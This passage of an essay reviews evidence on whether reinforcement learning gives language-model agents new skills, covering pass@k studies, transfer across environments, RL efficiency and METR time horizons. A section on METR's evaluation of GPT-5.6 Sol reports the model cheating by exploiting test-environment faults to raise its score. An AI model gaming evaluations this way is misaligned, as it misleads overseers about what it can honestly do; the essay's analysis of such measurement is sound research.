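Correct reasoning may also have little to do with the answer that follows it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting a model's reasoning short at different points and measuring how much its answer changed. After RL on 40 kinds of puzzle, the reasoning of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights affected its answers less than before on 19 of them. On 18, the reasoning ended up having almost no effect, as if the model had settled on its answer before it started to reason. The model was small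 and could learn many of the puzzles without writing out any reasoning, but the result still makes a better-looking solution uncertain evidence of what RL taught.

### Longer training

Another reply is that the RL runs Yue and colleagues studied were too short and too narrow. Wen and colleagues describe ProRL, a project in which Mingjie Liu and others trained a model with RL for much longer. The ProRL team reported new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged a loss of capacity as measured by pass@k. They suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the model could really explore.

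Wen and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Yang Chen and others that found gains from RL at up to 1,024 attempts. The gap persisted on LiveCodeBench, a continually updated set of programming problems. Yue and colleagues had tested other models on an earlier version and found that the original models caught up with the RL-trained ones. So crossing curves are common, but depend on the model, the problems and the training.

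### Putting old skills together

A model could also gain a skill by combining skills it already has. For example, if f reverses a word and g removes its vowels, then f(g(x)) removes the vowels and reverses what is left. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Lifan Yuan and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) that RL can give a model such combined skills when the base model lacks them, and report large gains in pass@k.

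*Composition-RL* (2026) applies a similar idea to mathematics by joining two problems so that the model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. Models trained on these pairs also did better on chains of three problems than models trained with RL on the original problems alone. The average scores were 69.4% and 40.3% for a model with 4 billion weights, and 78.4% and 58.5% for one with 30 billion. These averages don't show whether the models before RL could have solved the same chains with many more attempts.

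Some combinations of skills seem easier to learn through RL than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to handle more numbers than they had trained on and to write expressions with new structures. They learned balanced expressions, such as (2 + 3) × (7 − 5), before deeply nested ones. They remained unreliable on expressions with most of the nesting on the right, such as 2 + (3 × (7 − 5)). This may be because the model has to write the first number before it has worked out the rest, which takes some planning.

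*OMEGA* (2025) found less transfer to combined skills. After RL on separate mathematical skills, models often scored above 69% on each skill, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined them. Scores did not improve on problems that mixed greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. When a problem required a new kind of strategy, scores stayed near zero in most settings. This suggests that RL can teach a model to combine skills that fit together naturally but is much worse at getting it to find a new approach.

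### Ten steps in a row

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* offers an explanation for how RL could seem to create an ability while only strengthening old ones. As with AutoGPT's compounding errors, n independent steps that each succeed with probability p all succeed with probability

P = pⁿ

Raising the success rate on each step from 50% to 95% raises the success rate on a ten-step task from about 0.1% to about 60%. The table shows how the same improvement affects tasks of different lengths.

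| Steps | Success rate at 0.5 per step | Chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts, at 0.5 per step | Success rate at 0.95 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | Almost 100% | 77% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 63% | 60% |
| 20 | About 1 in a million | 0.1% | 36% |
| 50 | About 1 in 10¹⁵ | Practically zero | 8% |

The success rate less than doubles on a single step, but it rises about 600-fold on ten steps and about 376,000-fold on 20. Repeated sampling reveals the weaker model's ability on a five-step task, but no realistic number of attempts would reveal it on a 50-step task. This effect of task length could reconcile much of the evidence. Yue and colleagues mostly tested problems short enough for a base model to solve occasionally. On a long agent task, the same kind of training could appear to add a completely new ability.

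The study tested this with four invented systems of algebra, which models couldn't have memorised from the internet. One of them combined the positions of three rotors in a simplified Enigma machine. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models practised only single operations, then attempted expressions that combined two to five of them. The original models failed some problems in all 128 attempts. After RL, the models could solve 22.6% of those problems at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%.

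Success on a whole expression also closely followed the combined accuracy of its steps, as the formula predicts. But most of the problems that had seemed impossible did not become reliably solvable, and the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some operations they had done well.

Whether a task counts as "impossible" for a base model depends heavily on the number of attempts, so researchers could disagree about it while agreeing about what the model does. In the paper's example, RL raises the success rate on each of five steps from 30% to 70%, and on the whole task from 0.24% to about 17%. At 0.24%, a base model would fail all of 128 attempts about 73% of the time, and by the paper's standard it would then lack the ability. In 1,024 attempts it would succeed at least once about 92% of the time, and Yue and colleagues would then say it had the ability all along.

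In this example, RL has sharpened the model's old skills at individual steps, but doing the whole task reliably is new. The original model mainly lacks reliability. With a 0.5 chance of getting each step right, it would need about a thousand complete attempts to finish a ten-step task. If it received feedback after each step on whether that step was right, it would need only about 20 tries at single steps. RL could remove the need for this feedback by making each step more accurate or by teaching the model to detect its own mistakes. Teaching it to detect mistakes would add a good part of what Ruthenis means by agency.

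But the algebra problems test little else that belongs to agency. Each expression specifies the operations, so the model doesn't have to plan. Someone replacing a date library in 300 files has to work out the steps. If the model never comes up with a workable plan, that factor in the product is zero, and so is the whole product, however good the other steps become. Ruthenis's objection to Kokotajlo's curriculum amounts to this, since he thinks a model has almost no chance of finding the right representation of a complicated job.

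### How little has to change inside the model

Another way to tell whether RL adds skills is to see how much of the model it needs to change. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, froze the 7.6 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added an adjustment made from fixed random patterns. RL could set only 13 numbers, which controlled the strength of these patterns throughout the model. The numbers take up 26 bytes, about as much as 26 letters of text.

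With this adjustment, the model scored 91% on GSM8K. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper gives the untrained score as 76% in its text and 88.2% in its results table. The improvement is clearer on harder problems. Training just 13 numbers raised the average score across six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training every weight raised it to 55.2%, so the 13 numbers accounted for about two-thirds of the full improvement.

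Twenty-six bytes can't store much mathematical knowledge. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. *Tina* (2025) similarly proposes that small updates quickly teach a model the form of good reasoning and leave its knowledge mostly intact.

The small size of the update also fits how little information RL provides. Each attempt gets a reward of 0 or 1, which is at most one bit. Morris and colleagues trained on 7,500 GSM8K problems with four attempts at each over three passes, giving 90,000 rewards, or at most about 11 kilobytes of information about which attempts were right. A worked solution contains far more information, but much of it is incidental wording that the model also has to learn. When the researchers trained the same 13 numbers on worked solutions instead, the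 model reached only 83% on GSM8K.

These results may not apply widely. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in its earlier training. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, and only on models that had already been instruction-tuned. Because errors compound over many steps, a tiny change that made every step more reliable could also greatly improve a model's performance on long tasks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that RL added little mathematical knowledge, but it doesn't show whether RL can make a model do something it practically never did before.

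In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) traced which attention heads were active when a model worked on mathematics problems, before and during further training. Attention heads are the components that bring information from earlier text into the prediction of the next token. Fine-tuning on worked solutions activated many new heads, and most stayed active. RL activated only a few, and these came and went as the reward rose and fell. They concluded that RL mainly makes better use of the model's existing knowledge and internal pathways.

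This fits the contrast that Yue and colleagues drew between imitation and RL, but what the new heads do is unclear. When the researchers switched off some new heads in a small model trained on R1's reasoning, its AIME 2024 score fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. Doing the same in a larger model raised its score from 40.0% to 53.3%. The number of new heads is therefore a poor measure of how much skill a model has gained.

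### The same test with a search tool

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where the model works alone. An agent can also use what it learns from each action to choose the next. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends pass@k to cover such interaction. Its measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each can use up to T rounds of interaction.

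Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching a collection of ten paragraphs. The hardest questions required two searches in sequence. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent first had to identify the director. After reinforcement learning on 200 questions, they gave the agent 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions of this kind, with up to five rounds of searching.

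The original model solved 77 of the questions at least once, and the RL-trained model solved 81. The trained model was slightly worse on a single attempt, at 33.5% compared with 36.3%, and did better only as the number of attempts grew. This is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. Zhai and colleagues concluded that RL had expanded what the agent could do.

The difference is too small to support a strong conclusion. RL gained five questions and lost one. If RL had no real effect and each of those six changes was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On a set of mathematics problems where the agent had no search tool, RL gained three problems and lost three, so the total stayed at 84. RL also made single attempts slightly worse, which is odd because it directly rewards their success.

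Zhai and colleagues' own analysis of how the agent changed fits the idea that RL surfaces old skills. The trained agent was no better than the original at using long chains of searches, and both stopped benefiting after two rounds. RL had mostly shifted the agent towards strategies the original model already used.

Imitation did worse in this experiment. Fine-tuning on expert solutions to the same 200 questions reduced the number solved at least once from 77 to 73. The agent also tried only about 15 different search sequences per question, down from 40. Although imitation widened what a model could do when the teacher was R1, its effect depends on the demonstrations, and a narrow set can crowd out useful alternatives.

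A question that takes two searches is a very short task. Success rates multiply across dependent steps, so RL should make little difference to what an agent can do on such questions given enough attempts, even if it makes a great difference on longer ones. A better test would use tasks with 20 or 50 dependent steps and measure the base model's success on each step separately.

### What each view gains

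*OMEGA* gives the most support to the view that language models lack general agency, because it found that RL rarely led models to new strategies even when they had learned the separate skills. Yue and colleagues' results support that view less than they may seem to, because they suggest that any general agency in a trained agent was already latent before RL. Sceptics would do better to argue that RL improves the routine steps but never supplies the planning.

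The 13 trained numbers and the base models that catch up given enough attempts support the view that agency is latent. For long tasks, supporters of that view need evidence about the individual steps, including planning and recovery from mistakes. A base model that would finish a job once in 10¹⁵ attempts has a latent ability only in a very weak sense, unless someone can show that it already does each part of the job reasonably often.

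The strongest support for the view that training can supply agency is that success rates multiply across the steps of a task. RL could therefore enable a model to finish a whole task by making each step reliable enough, even if it adds no new skills. Wen and colleagues point out that most published studies use models with at most 32 billion weights, because RL is so expensive. Even if RL mostly sharpened old skills in these small models, training larger models for much longer could still enable them to use those skills competently over long tasks, provided that planning is one of them.

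## Whether agents trained by reinforcement learning cope with unfamiliar tasks, and at what cost

Ruthenis's second premise is that RL costs more and more and that its results fail to generalise. In *A Bear Case* he predicted that RL would make LLMs reliable at some fixed tasks, and that they would "reliably fall flat on their faces" anywhere else. Whether he was right depends partly on how different the new task is. Suppose a developer trains an agent in a simulated clothes shop.

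| Kind of change | What is different | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New instance | The particular task | A customer wants a coat instead of shoes |
| New environment of the same kind | The data, the rules and the details of the tools | An airline's booking system |
| New scaffold or tool set | The software through which the agent acts and remembers | The same shop with other commands or a shorter memory |
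| New domain | The kind of work | An experiment in a chemistry laboratory |

A general agent should cope with all four changes, but much of the evidence that RL works covers only new instances, because researchers often train and test an agent in the same environment.

### Training in one environment

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights in one environment at a time and tested them in five. The five were WebShop, a simulated online shop; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions using a search engine; TextCraft, where it crafts items from the game Minecraft; ALFWorld, where it does household chores; and BabyAI, where it moves around a simple grid.

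Agents had little trouble with new tasks in the environment they were trained in. Training on only the easier WebShop tasks raised the larger model's score on the harder ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. Its gains in other environments were much smaller.

| Training environment | Change in that environment (points) | Average change in the other four (points) |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 |
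| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained about 41 points where it trained and 3.4 elsewhere.

One gain was much larger than the averages suggest. Training on SearchQA raised the model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%, although it had never practised shopping. The original model tended to paste the customer's whole request into the shop's search bar. After SearchQA, it searched for the important details and picked them out of the results, a skill useful in many jobs.

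Training in BabyAI instead cut the WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list. An agent trained in ALFWorld also failed in SearchQA by repeating nearly identical searches that returned the same results. Ruthenis describes similar loops.

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) got worse results with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory). Because the model could hardly do some of the tasks, they first fine-tuned it on example runs from every environment except Sokoban. They then trained it with RL for 150 steps in a single environment.

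Training in ALFWorld raised the model's success rate there from 21.9% to 82.5%. But its success rate fell from 38.3% to 30.5% in WebShop, from 14.1% to 9.8% in Sokoban and from 18.0% to 10.0% in SciWorld. Whichever environment the model trained in, it got worse at the other three. The average loss was about 4.4 points, compared with an average gain of 36 points in the training environment.

Part of this loss was probably forgetting, since the model had recently practised in most of these environments. The two studies also found opposite effects for the same pair of environments. Training in ALFWorld made Liu and colleagues' model worse at WebShop, but it raised the WebShop score of Xi and colleagues' larger model from 28.6% to 34.3%. So transfer seems to depend on the starting model and the training method as well as on how similar the environments are.

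Liu and colleagues found a simple way to reduce the harm RL does to performance outside the training environment. In half of the agent's training runs, they added irrelevant text to what it saw, such as a description of a monitor showing a shopping page in an ALFWorld kitchen. This raised the agent's combined score outside its training environment in all six comparisons. For example, an agent trained in WebShop scored 21.9% in ALFWorld before RL, 17.0% after RL without the added text, and 25.8% after RL with it.

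Training on Sokoban or SciWorld also harmed other skills less than training on ALFWorld did, although ALFWorld is more realistic than Sokoban. Liu and colleagues think this is because Sokoban and SciWorld give the agent more information to sort through and require longer plans. Because they used only four environments, they call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

These results fit Ruthenis's prediction quite well. But they come from small models trained in one environment, while Kokotajlo expected general agency to come from training in many.

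### Training in hundreds of environments

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, had GPT-5 write the environments. It started with a description such as "an online shopping platform", listed ten tasks users might want done, then wrote a database, the tools for using it and code for checking the results. This produced 1,000 environments in areas such as shopping, travel and finance.

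The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 526 of these environments, for up to 96 steps of 1,024 attempts each. They then tested them on three outside benchmarks. BFCL tests whether a model calls software functions correctly. τ²-bench consists of customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. MCP-Universe uses real services connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to use outside tools.

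All three models improved overall on all three benchmarks. The 8-billion-weight model's score rose from 53.8% to 65.9% on BFCL, from 26.4% to 33.5% on τ²-bench and from 6.7% to 11.2% on MCP-Universe. This is a clear success, especially on τ²-bench, because the training had not included conversations with customers. But the training had covered travel and shopping, so this is mostly transfer to new environments of the same kind.

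The gains were also smaller on longer tasks. On BFCL, the same model gained 26.7 points on tasks with the fewest tool calls and only 1.1 on those with the most. If RL had made every step more reliable, the longest tasks should have had the largest proportional gains, because success rates multiply across steps. The gains were more even on τ²-bench, at 9.3 points on the simplest tasks and 4.5 on the hardest. Wang and colleagues conclude that performance on hard tasks depends on the model's intrinsic capabilities.

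In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Renmin University and ByteDance built 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools, using databases that an agent had compiled from the web. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 40,000 runs by a stronger ByteDance model, then trained them with RL on 5,000 tasks. They also tested the 8-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues had trained.

| Benchmark | Original Qwen3-8B | After Wang and colleagues' training | After Dong and colleagues' training |
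|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL V4 | 40.4% | 40.0% | 51.4% |
| τ²-bench | 26.2% | 34.4% | 61.8% |
| MCP-Mark | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.9% |

The gain that Wang and colleagues reported on τ²-bench held up, but their model showed no improvement on this newer version of BFCL or on MCP-Mark, another test with real services. Dong and colleagues' model improved much more, though some of that improvement may have come from imitating the stronger model rather than from RL. Their model was still far behind GPT-5.2, which scored 53.1% on MCP-Mark.

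Performance on less similar work improved too, but not by much. On Claw-Eval, a set of difficult tasks for AI assistants, the score rose from 25.6% to 30.5%. Dong and colleagues also report gains on software repair and web research benchmarks without training specifically for them.

Developers of larger open models use the same approach. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek created thousands of executable environments for its V3.2 model but released neither the environments nor the software that generates them. Outside researchers therefore can't repeat the training with half the environments to see what the other half contributed. Wang's and Dong's teams also reported their own results, though the retest partially checks Wang's.

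### When the scaffold changes

The two teams disagree even more about EnvScaler, an earlier project that trained an agent on 191 synthetic environments. Wang and colleagues found that its 8-billion-weight model scored 17 points below the original Qwen3-8B on BFCL, while Dong and colleagues, using the later version, found that it scored 7 points above.

The difference may come partly from the testing software. Wang and colleagues made agents reach every tool through two general commands, one to list the tools and one to call them. This may have handicapped EnvScaler's agent. It may also have lowered the original model's score, in which case some of the gain from Wang and colleagues' training came from learning to use the interface.

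They also directly tested a change of scaffold. They trained a model with 4 billion weights in a scaffold that showed it only the last three turns of each task. On τ²-bench, the trained model scored 22.6% with the same short memory but 9.4% when the scaffold showed it the whole history. Before training, the model had scored 15.8%. The extra information made the trained agent worse, although a general agent should be able to ignore what it doesn't need.

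A model trained with full histories handled the switch to short ones better, scoring 16.1% with short histories and 15.9% with full ones. But training had hardly improved its performance. On BFCL, switching the model trained with short histories to full ones lowered its score by less than 3 points, so the drop was largest in long conversations.

Developers could try to prevent this by varying the scaffold during training. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes this and notes that projects with many tasks and environments often use a single harness. An agent that has practised with several kinds of memory has less reason to rely on the quirks of one. Likewise, an agent couldn't have depended on BabyAI's list of actions if half of its training environments had left the list out.

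### What one pass or fail can teach

A pass or fail provides very little information, especially when one result is almost certain. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the average information in its result, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The average information from a pass-or-fail outcome peaks at 1 bit per attempt, when the success rate p is 0.5. It falls to about 0.47 bits at a success rate of 1 in 10, and to about 0.011 bits at 1 in 1,000. At that last rate, nearly every attempt fails, so a failure is expected and the model learns almost nothing from it.

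An agent may read and write a great deal of text to get this information. Dong and colleagues allowed up to 80,000 tokens per attempt. If each attempt uses all of them, a model that succeeds half the time gets one bit per 80,000 tokens, and one that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts gets one bit per 7 million. A model that learns by predicting text, by contrast, gets a correction at every token.

The curriculum that Kokotajlo proposed would help by keeping the success rate near one half, but it wouldn't shorten the attempts. If a 100-hour task takes 100 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, each bit of information also takes 100 times as many tokens to obtain, even under an ideal curriculum. That increase is only proportional to the length of the task. Ruthenis suspected exponential growth, which would occur if developers skipped the curriculum and trained directly on long tasks, or if longer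 tasks also required rapidly growing amounts of information.

Bits also differ in usefulness. Much of the information in a page of text concerns its exact wording, while a reward shows whether a whole plan worked. In Wang and colleagues' training, an attempt could end in success, partial success or failure, or with a badly formatted command at any of 20 steps. Those 23 possible results carry less than 5 bits per attempt, so the 98,304 attempts in the longest runs provided at most about 56 kilobytes of reward information. Yet the models improved on outside tests. This suggests that they already had most of the skills they needed, as does the finding that training 13 numbers was enough to improve a model's mathematics.

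### Ord's estimate

The philosopher Toby Ord has made the best-known case that RL is a very inefficient way to train models. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), he argues that an hour of RL gives a model between a thousandth and a millionth as much information to learn from as an hour of text prediction.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published benchmark results for its reasoning models to compare two ways of using more computation to improve performance, training a model with more RL and letting the finished model think for longer. He found that 10,000 times as much RL produced the same gain as 100 times as much thinking. Matching the gain from x times as much thinking therefore takes roughly x² times as much RL.

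In a forum version of the argument, *How well does RL scale?*, Ord extends this to the jumps between generations of GPT:

1. Each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much computation for text prediction.
2. Other researchers estimate that a model would need about 1,000 times as much thinking to get the same benefit.
3. Squaring 1,000 gives 1,000,000, so a similar jump would take about a million times as much RL.

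Ord thinks developers managed the first large increases in RL only because they started with so little of it. Further increases of that size would soon be impractical, so most later gains would have to come from longer thinking, which customers pay for every time they use the model.

One reader pointed out a gap in Ord's explanation. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much computation as text prediction to reach each result, the next tenfold increase in computation would still bring the same improvement. The small amount of information RL gains per unit of computation explains the poor returns only if that amount falls as training continues. It might fall for agents, because they move on to longer tasks, where each reward takes more tokens to earn. Ord accepted that low information couldn't explain the whole pattern.

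In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI replied that the evidence on RL scaling is limited and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. If so, an agent too expensive to run this year may be affordable next year, even if RL remains inefficient.

Ord's figures make Ruthenis's claim about rising costs more plausible. But they come from a few models by one company and describe reasoning benchmarks, so the million-fold figure is a very rough guide to training agents. The figures also don't measure transfer. Training could produce skills that work in many places or only one, whether or not the method is efficient.

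### What buying environments shows

The leading AI companies publish few details about what they spend on RL environments. Open projects show how much costs can vary with the kind of environment. Wang and colleagues paid about $57 for GPT-5 to produce 100 samples at every stage of their process, which suggests roughly $570 for 1,000 environments. Using GPT-5 to judge the attempts added about $1.80 per training step, or $173 over 96 steps. These figures exclude the cost of the computers that ran the training.

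The environments were cheap partly because they were simple and flawed. Two other models inspected 100 of them. One flagged bugs in 74% and the other in 83%, and by their counts bugs blocked between 11% and 14% of the tasks. Environments built by people cost much more. *SPADE* (2026) describes RLVE, a set of 400 environments that researchers engineered by hand, each with its own checking program.

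Patel takes developers' need for so much practice material as a sign that models lack a general ability to learn, but variety may be what makes a model general. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) explains the difference between giving an agent more tasks and giving it more environments. An agent that trains in a single environment, E₀, is rewarded for anything that raises V(E₀), its average success there, including a habit that depends on an accident of that environment. An agent that trains in many is rewarded for raising

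J = average of V(E) over the environments E

A habit that works only in E₀ now adds very little to J and may reduce it, so RL should favour habits that help nearly everywhere.

Language models were similarly trained to predict text from enormous numbers of documents, and few people would conclude from this that they could discuss only those documents. But people had already written the text, while somebody has to build each reinforcement learning environment. Human learners also need far less text or practice in environments than models do. Training on varied environments could therefore produce skills that transfer to new tasks, and Patel could still be right that models learn very inefficiently.

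Companies' spending on many training environments is, alone, weak evidence about whether skills transfer between jobs. They would need an environment for every job they wanted to sell agents for if skills hardly transferred, but they would also need many if variety produced transfer. It would be more informative if they stopped needing a new environment for each new kind of job.

Some researchers are trying to avoid building training environments for particular jobs. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), models train in an ordinary computer environment on general tasks that depend on supplied documents, and they have to explore the computer to find the relevant material. If habits learned this way also worked in offices and laboratories, a developer could replace many specialised simulators with a single general one.

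### Scores on unseen environments

The most useful measurement would be a curve showing how well agents do in environments they have never seen, depending on how many they trained in:

T(n) = average score on unseen environments after training on n environments

If transfer is weak, T(n) should stay nearly flat, except on environments very similar to those in training. If RL mainly brings out latent agency, T(n) should rise after a few varied environments, then level off once little is left to bring out. If variety builds agency, T(n) should keep rising as developers add new kinds of environment.

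Dong and colleagues have published the longest such curve, from 0 to 1,978 environments. The average score across four test areas rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, steeply up to 500 environments and more slowly after that. Wang and colleagues found that training on 10 environments made their smallest model much worse, while 100 helped and 526 helped more. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports a shorter curve for three small Qwen3 models. Their scores on long BFCL tasks rose more between 50 and 75 environments than between 75 and 85, partly because the second step added only 10 environments and the first added 25.

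These curves are evidence against the claim that RL fails to generalise at all, but they are less informative about how far it generalises. Dong and colleagues' curve starts from the original Qwen3-8B, so the overall rise includes the effect of imitating a stronger model. Scores in one test area, web search, rose from 7% to 47%, which accounts for half of the average gain. The flattening after 500 environments could mean that the model had little latent ability left to bring out, that a model of this size can't learn much more, or that the later environments added little new. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), a survey, also warns of diminishing returns from simply adding more varied environments.

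A better experiment would start every run from the same model and give each the same total number of attempts, spread over 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 environments. Otherwise, a model that trains in more environments may do better because it has practised more. Researchers would also need to keep whole categories of work out of training. Dong and colleagues sorted their environments into 20 broad categories, so they could train on 19 and test on the remaining one, using a scaffold the agent had never seen.

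The researchers should plot separate curves for short and long tasks. A rise on short tasks alone would mean that the agents had learned to use unfamiliar tools. If the curve for long tasks in the excluded category also kept rising, that would be strong evidence against Ruthenis's prediction. If that curve stayed flat up to 10,000 environments for both large and small models, he would have much better evidence than he had in March 2025.

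## How far agents now get on long tasks with little help

Most studies of transfer use small models because training the largest ones is expensive. A more direct test of Ruthenis's conclusion is to give leading models long jobs in a general-purpose scaffold and see how far they get. METR has done this since it introduced the time-horizon metric in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

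### What METR measures

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the measurement works roughly like this:

1. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates.
2. METR chooses a scaffold for the model, such as ReAct or Claude Code, and fixes spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks.
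3. It runs the agent six times on each task in a larger set and checks the results automatically. Reviewers look for runs that cheated.
4. It fits a curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t.

The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵇ]

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the agent completes 80% of four-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

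The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. It also averages over very uneven results. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This fits Ruthenis's description of models that do one task well and fail at a similar one, although it doesn't show that the training data contained solutions to the tasks GPT-5 solved.

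METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because different people could do them separately. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem and the agent has to remember what it has already tried. METR's test is therefore relevant to agency as Ruthenis defines it.

### From minutes to a working week

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
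|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The dates are the models' release dates, except for Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May. The first four values come from the table METR published in January 2026. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20%.

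Even with that correction, the horizon grew more than 200-fold in about three years. GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes also helps explain what happened to AutoGPT. With that horizon and b = 1, an agent would complete a one-hour task about 6% of the time, and people were giving AutoGPT longer tasks, such as building whole websites.

In November 2026, METR published new measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to The Information's account of the results, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The account is second-hand, but it fits the earlier measurements, since a horizon of 16 hours in the spring would reach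 40 hours after about five months at that rate.

Long time horizons are much less certain than short ones. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the suite it had been using, and the technology site The Decoder notes that only five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so it estimated the lengths of the rest. The result can change with the choice of tasks. For example, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite and 3 hours 34 minutes on the larger one.

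### Three values for one model

Scoring can affect an agent's measured time horizon even more than the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden methods. Sol's measured horizon depends on how evaluators score these attempts.

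| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these values robust. The middle interval is so wide because leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

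METR's usual rule is clearly right for a customer, because an agent that finds the hidden answers hasn't done the work. How to count cheating as evidence about agency is less obvious. Finding an unintended way to a high score can take planning and persistence, and an agent that did this over many steps had not lost its way in the sense Ruthenis means. But it was pursuing a good score instead of the task it had been given. The run is therefore some evidence that the agent can pursue a goal, and no evidence that it could have completed the task honestly.

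### Clean tasks and messy work

METR largely agrees with Ruthenis that its test environments are cleaner than real work. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that software can check, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. In METR's research, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance fell substantially when evaluators judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

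Byrnes also distinguishes work that one person can hand to another from work that depends on accumulated understanding. METR compares agents with people who have little or no background knowledge of the project, such as new employees or freelancers, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can replace eight hours of work by someone who has spent years on the same software. But an agent debugging a system for the equivalent of a week has to build up some understanding of it along the way. Success at such tasks would therefore be stronger evidence against Byrnes's view than success at short ones, though METR's suite still leaves out the knowledge that people bring to a job.

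The suite also consists mostly of software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method, with less detailed data, to other work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

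AI companies have begun to publish results from their staff's work, which is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed research tasks by themselves.

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

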